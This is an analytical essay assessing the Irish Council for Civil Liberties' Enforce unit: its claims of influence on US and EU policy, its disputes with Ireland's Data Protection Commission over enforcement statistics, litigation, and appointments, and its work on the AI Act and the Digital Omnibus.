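ICCL wrote of its work in 2023 that the research "was decisive in shoring up the Biden Administration's tough posture against Big Tech". That posture predated the reports. Joe Biden appointed Lina Khan, a prominent critic of the large technology companies, to chair the FTC in 2021, and his Justice Department sued Google over its advertising technology in January 2023. Concern in Washington about RTB and national security also predated the reports. In April 2021, a group of senators asked Google and other advertising companies which foreign firms received their auction data.

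"Shoring up" is a more modest claim, and some later events fit it. In February 2024 Biden signed an executive order restricting the sale of Americans' sensitive data to hostile countries, and Congress passed its own law two months later. Both measures addressed the danger Enforce had described. But the Duke researchers had described it too, using data they had bought, and we can't tell from the timing whose work persuaded anyone.

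Mobilewalla, an American data company, is a better example for ICCL. In December 2024 the FTC accused it of collecting people's data from RTB auctions and keeping the data even when it lost the auction. ICCL said the agency had acted "following" a submission that ICCL led with the Open Markets Institute and the Trans Atlantic Consumer Dialogue, a coalition of consumer groups. The FTC's case closely matched Enforce's long-standing argument that losing bidders can keep the data they receive. But members of Congress had been questioning Mobilewalla since 2020, when it published an analysis of the phones of people at racial justice protests, so the FTC had other reasons to look at the company.

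Enforce probably gave American officials useful evidence for a policy they already favoured. To justify the word "decisive", ICCL would need to name a decision that would have gone differently without the reports, and it does not do so in its account of the year.

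## How does Enforce press regulators and lawmakers to act?

Ryan's campaign against the DPC began well before ICCL launched Enforce. In September 2021, Ryan and Toner reported in *Europe's enforcement paralysis* that the DPC had left 98% of its major cross-border cases unresolved, and called Ireland the GDPR's "worst bottleneck". The DPC has disputed ICCL's statistics ever since.

### What the 98% measures

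Ryan and Toner took their case count from the European Data Protection Board, which listed the DPC as lead authority in 164 cases in May 2021. They then used freedom of information requests to find out how many draft decisions each regulator had sent to its counterparts. The DPC had sent four in three years, so they counted the other 160 cases as unresolved. Spain's regulator had sent 41 on a smaller budget.

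Graham Doyle, a deputy commissioner at the DPC, called the statistics inaccurate. He told ITPro that the DPC had received more than 1,200 cross-border complaints from other regulators and resolved over 600 of them (*Irish data regulator fails to resolve 98% of big tech GDPR cases*). In a 2022 letter to Helen Dixon, then the commissioner, Herrick objected that the DPC had not explained what it meant by a "concluded" complaint (*Annual report and remarks on the occasion of its launch*).

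Thirteen days later the DPC published a breakdown. By the end of 2021 it had concluded 634 of the 969 complaints it handled as lead authority, or 65%, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC publishes statistical report on handling of cross-border complaints* (2022). Of the concluded complaints, 544 ended in an "amicable resolution", a settlement between the complainant and the company.

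Both sides' figures can be right, because one case may combine many complaints and a complaint can end without a draft decision. Suppose a man asks a social network to delete his account and it ignores him. If the DPC persuades the company to delete it, the DPC can close his complaint. But the other regulators then have no draft decision to examine, and the company may keep ignoring other people. The DPC's figure measures how many complainants got some kind of result, while ICCL's measures how rarely the DPC proposed a binding decision about a company's conduct.

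"Unresolved" is too strong for ICCL's figure, since some of the 160 cases may have ended in settlements. Even so, four draft decisions in three years is very few for the lead authority of Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft. Germany's federal regulator, Ulrich Kelber, made much the same criticism. The Irish Times' *Ireland is ‘worst bottleneck’ for enforcing EU data privacy law* reported him as saying that Ireland had concluded four of the 196 cases it led by the end of 2020, while Germany had closed 52 of 176.

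### Overruled decisions and unpaid fines

In May 2023 ICCL calculated that the European Data Protection Board had overruled 75% of the DPC's decisions in EU-wide cases, and it demanded tougher action, according to The Irish Times (2023). The board had overruled another country's regulator only once. The percentage is based on few decisions, and leaving out three from January 2023 raises it to 88%. Dixon said on television that she was "not sure it is even a statistic". ICCL replied in its *Statement on remarks by Data Protection Commissioner on RTE Six One News* (2023) that the board had outvoted her in each case.

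The board can overrule the DPC even when the DPC has found against a company. For example, the DPC proposed to fine WhatsApp about €50 million, but raised the fine to €225 million after other regulators and the board intervened.

The Data Protection Commission (DPC) defends its record mainly by pointing to the size of its fines, but some of them were larger because other regulators insisted on heavier penalties. In February 2024 its spokesman told The Irish Times (2024) that it had imposed close to €3 billion in fines in five years and had taken 85% of GDPR enforcement actions across Europe in 2023. The 85% presumably refers to the value of fines, not the number of cases. The DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the total since May 2018 at €4.04 billion.

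Companies have paid only a small part of the DPC's fines. ECPMF's *Open Letter* (2025), which ICCL signed in October 2025, put the share collected at 0.16%, which would be about €6.5 million. But the state receives a fine only after a court confirms it, and companies often challenge fines in court, so slow collection is weak evidence that the DPC is unwilling to enforce the law.

The largest fine of 2025 was €530 million, against TikTok, for sending European users' data to China. The DPC also banned the transfers, which by Ryan's standard matters more than the fine because it would force TikTok to change how it operates. By June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering the ban after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026). The DPC had also opened a second inquiry because TikTok had discovered that some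 European data was stored on servers in China.

### Ryan's case against the DPC

Ryan also tried to get the courts to order the DPC to act. In May 2019, eight months after his complaint about real-time bidding (RTB), the DPC had opened an inquiry into Google's auctions on its own initiative. The inquiry looked at whether Google had a legal basis for using people's data, whether it was open about what it did, and how long it kept the data. The inquiry left out security, the main point of Ryan's complaint, and the DPC told him it would deal with his complaint in line with the inquiry's progress.

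He sued in 2022, asking the High Court to declare that the DPC had not investigated with "all due diligence" and to order it to proceed with the security question. The DPC said it had not refused to investigate anything and had only decided what to do first. The High Court dismissed his claim in August 2023, as The Irish Times' *Court backs Data Protection Commission over Google inquiry* (2023) reported.

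Ryan appealed, and lost again in the Irish Court of Appeal in *Ryan v Data Protection Commission* (2024). Mr Justice Binchy pointed out that Ryan was objecting to a system that sends data beyond Google's control by design, not to a leak or a theft, and that the inquiry was already examining whether that design was lawful and transparent. If the DPC found that Google had no legal basis for the auctions, it would very likely stop them, and nobody would need to decide the security question. Ryan argued that Google could respond to such a finding simply by changing how it asked for consent. The judge held that a regulator must handle every complaint but may choose a sensible order. In October 2024 the Irish Supreme Court refused him leave to appeal further in *Johnny Ryan -v- The Data Protection Commission and Google Ireland Limited* (2024).

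Ryan lost at every stage, but the courts did not decide whether the DPC was too slow. Binchy accepted that the inquiry was "taking a long time" and noted that Ryan had not argued that the time was unreasonable. The result is discouraging for other complainants because a regulator in Ireland can now put off part of a complaint for years if it is investigating something closely related and keeps the complainant informed.

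In November 2025 Dale Sunderland, one of the DPC's commissioners, said the inquiry should reach preliminary conclusions in the first quarter of 2026 (Newman, 2025, *Irish Google adtech probe draft conclusion due in early 2026, official says*). The DPC does not appear to have published a decision as of late 2026, more than seven years after it opened the inquiry.

### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

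ICCL had more success against the European Commission, which must ensure that member states apply EU law and can take them to court if they don't. Ryan and Toner argued that the Commission lacked the data to do this job for the GDPR. They wanted every regulator to publish quarterly figures on how long each case took and how often the regulator used each of its powers.

ICCL wrote to the justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, in September 2021. In late November it complained about the Commission to the European Ombudsman (ICCL, 2021). The Ombudsman's findings cannot force an institution to change. In January 2023, 16 months after the letter, the Commission undertook to monitor large GDPR investigations. ICCL complained again about a "56 month" gap in monitoring data, roughly the time between the GDPR's start and that undertaking.

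The monitoring procedure that ICCL won has produced little that the public can see, and there is no public evidence yet that it has sped up enforcement. National regulators send their reports to the Commission in confidence, and ICCL's own lists of achievements mention the undertaking but no case that moved faster because of it. In October 2025, ICCL and 40 other groups were still asking the Commission for a plan to prioritise GDPR enforcement. Their letter, published by the digital rights network EDRi (2025), described delays in Ireland as "systemic".

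### The appointment of Niamh Sweeney

In 2021 ICCL asked the Irish government to appoint two more data protection commissioners, because the DPC had only one. The government expanded the DPC to three commissioners, but ICCL strongly opposed its choice of Niamh Sweeney as the third. The justice minister, Jim O'Callaghan, appointed her in September 2025 for five years from 13 October, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Extra commissioner for Data Protection appointed* (2025). She had been head of public policy for both Facebook and WhatsApp, which belong to Meta, one of the companies the DPC supervises.

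A rival candidate for the Data Protection Commission (DPC) appointment made an official complaint because the interview panel included a lawyer who had worked for large technology companies, the Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission* reported. In late October, ICCL complained to the European Commission that Ireland had not done enough to protect the DPC's independence. It also objected that the panel had no technical experts, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment* (2025).

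The Department of Justice said it was "fully satisfied" with the appointment, according to the Irish Examiner's *Department 'fully satisfied' with appointment of ex-Meta lobbyist to Data Protection Commission*. A Commission spokesman said the Commission was "not empowered to take action" on such appointments.

The October letters to the Commission and the Irish government relied partly on a European Court of Justice ruling against Hungary for ending a data protection supervisor's term early. That ruling protects regulators from removal, so it gives limited help in challenging an appointment. The criticism of the panel is stronger, because the GDPR requires a transparent appointment process. Sweeney's critics began writing their letters within days of her taking office, so they could not point to any biased decision by her. Questions about conflicts of interest continued when she discussed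 her role at a privacy conference in Washington in 2026, according to Bracy (2026), in *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment*.

In November 2026, UN experts said that a job in the private sector "does not automatically compromise independence", but that selection panels should be impartial and should identify conflicts of interest before an appointment, according to Irish Legal News' *UN experts*. They also highlighted Ireland's central role in enforcing the GDPR. Their statement does not bind the government, but it supports ICCL's argument that the selection process matters as well as the person selected.

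### The AI Act

ICCL claims in its 2023 annual report that the European Parliament took up "almost all of our proposed improvements" when it rewrote the draft AI Act, and that the European Commission corrected technical errors ICCL had found. The report does not list the improvements or the errors. The Parliament adopted its redraft in June 2023, before Enforce's launch. The redraft was an opening position for negotiations with the member states, so proposals the Parliament accepted could still be left out of the final law.

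Two proposals that Shrishak made publicly in 2022, on general-purpose AI and on preventing serious incidents, give some indication of his influence on the AI Act. The Commission's original draft largely missed general-purpose AI because it sorted AI systems by their intended use. The final Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Shrishak got what he wanted on general-purpose AI, but after the release of ChatGPT many others were asking for the same thing.

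The final Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks before sale and normally to report a serious incident within 15 days. Both duties were already in the Commission's draft, so he gained less on incidents, though the Act adds a duty to investigate an incident after reporting it.

ICCL opposes police use of facial recognition, and the rules on it changed considerably after the Parliament's vote. The redraft would have banned live facial recognition in public places outright. The final Act lets police use it for certain purposes, such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. ICCL's "almost all" may be accurate for the redraft, but it does not describe ICCL's influence on the law well.

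Since its launch, Enforce has focused on how the Act will work in practice. In July 2024 it advised the Irish government on national enforcement. That September it urged the Commission to look closely at candidates for the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. ICCL said this was necessary because AI companies had invested heavily in academic research.

In February 2025 Enforce criticised the Commission's guidelines on what counts as an AI system, saying that they "fail to provide clarity". The definition matters because the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI apply only to systems that meet it. It depends largely on whether a system "infers" how to produce its output from the data it receives, and older statistical methods are hard to classify. For example, a bank might score loan applicants using logistic regression, which estimates the probability of an outcome such as a default.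 The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI, but the guidelines exclude some uses of logistic regression as basic data processing, while accepting that such models can infer. Enforce had a point, because the bank could reasonably be unsure whether the rules apply to it.

Enforce has had mixed results with recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what people see online. In November 2023, electoral authorities in the African Union adopted guidelines that ICCL had worked on for a year. Under these guidelines, recommender systems based on intimate data about people must not be switched on by default. In May 2024, however, Ireland's media regulator removed measures on recommender systems from its online safety code, which disappointed ICCL.

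### The European Parliament and Claude

Enforce has also criticised lawmakers for their own use of AI. In October 2024 the European Parliament chose Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help people search its archives. In April 2025 Enforce published a critique headed "How not to deploy generative AI", in which it said that Claude could not correctly name the first president of the European Commission, Walter Hallstein.

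Getting such a basic fact of EU history wrong is embarrassing for an archive tool, but one wrong answer does not show how often the tool fails. Anthropic has also released much more capable models since then. Shrishak and his co-authors later objected to the lack of an independent evaluation, and that objection has held up better because using a newer model would not resolve it.

### The Digital Omnibus

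In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the GDPR, the AI Act and other digital laws, to reduce the cost of complying with overlapping rules. For example, a company hit by a cyberattack may have to report it separately under several laws, and the Commission proposed a single place to report it. In its annual report, the DPC noted the debate over whether regulation was stifling innovation and said the two "can and must co-exist".

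ICCL opposes weakening the GDPR. The October 2025 letter to the Commission warned of plans to reduce safeguards "under the guise of simplification", and Ryan had argued that American companies would benefit most. His argument is most convincing on AI training, because Google and Meta hold far more personal data than any European start-up, and less convincing on reporting rules, where a small company with no compliance department may have the most to gain.

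The most disputed change would make it easier to use personal data without consent to develop and operate AI. Companies can sometimes do this already, because the GDPR lets them rely on a "legitimate interest" if people's rights do not outweigh it. The European Data Protection Board accepted in December 2024 that this could apply to AI models. The proposal would give developers more certainty and make it harder for regulators to object. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, warned that everything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game for AI corporations", as quoted in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026).

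The change was still a proposal in late November 2026. Of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Ireland's financial sector, 64% opposed it, according to Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*. Their job is to apply such rules, so the result doesn't show what businesses in general think. Ireland holds the rotating presidency of the EU Council until the end of December, so its government is in charge of finding a compromise among the member states. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), a leaked draft from the Irish presidency would put AI companies' interest in profit ahead of Europeans' fundamental rights.
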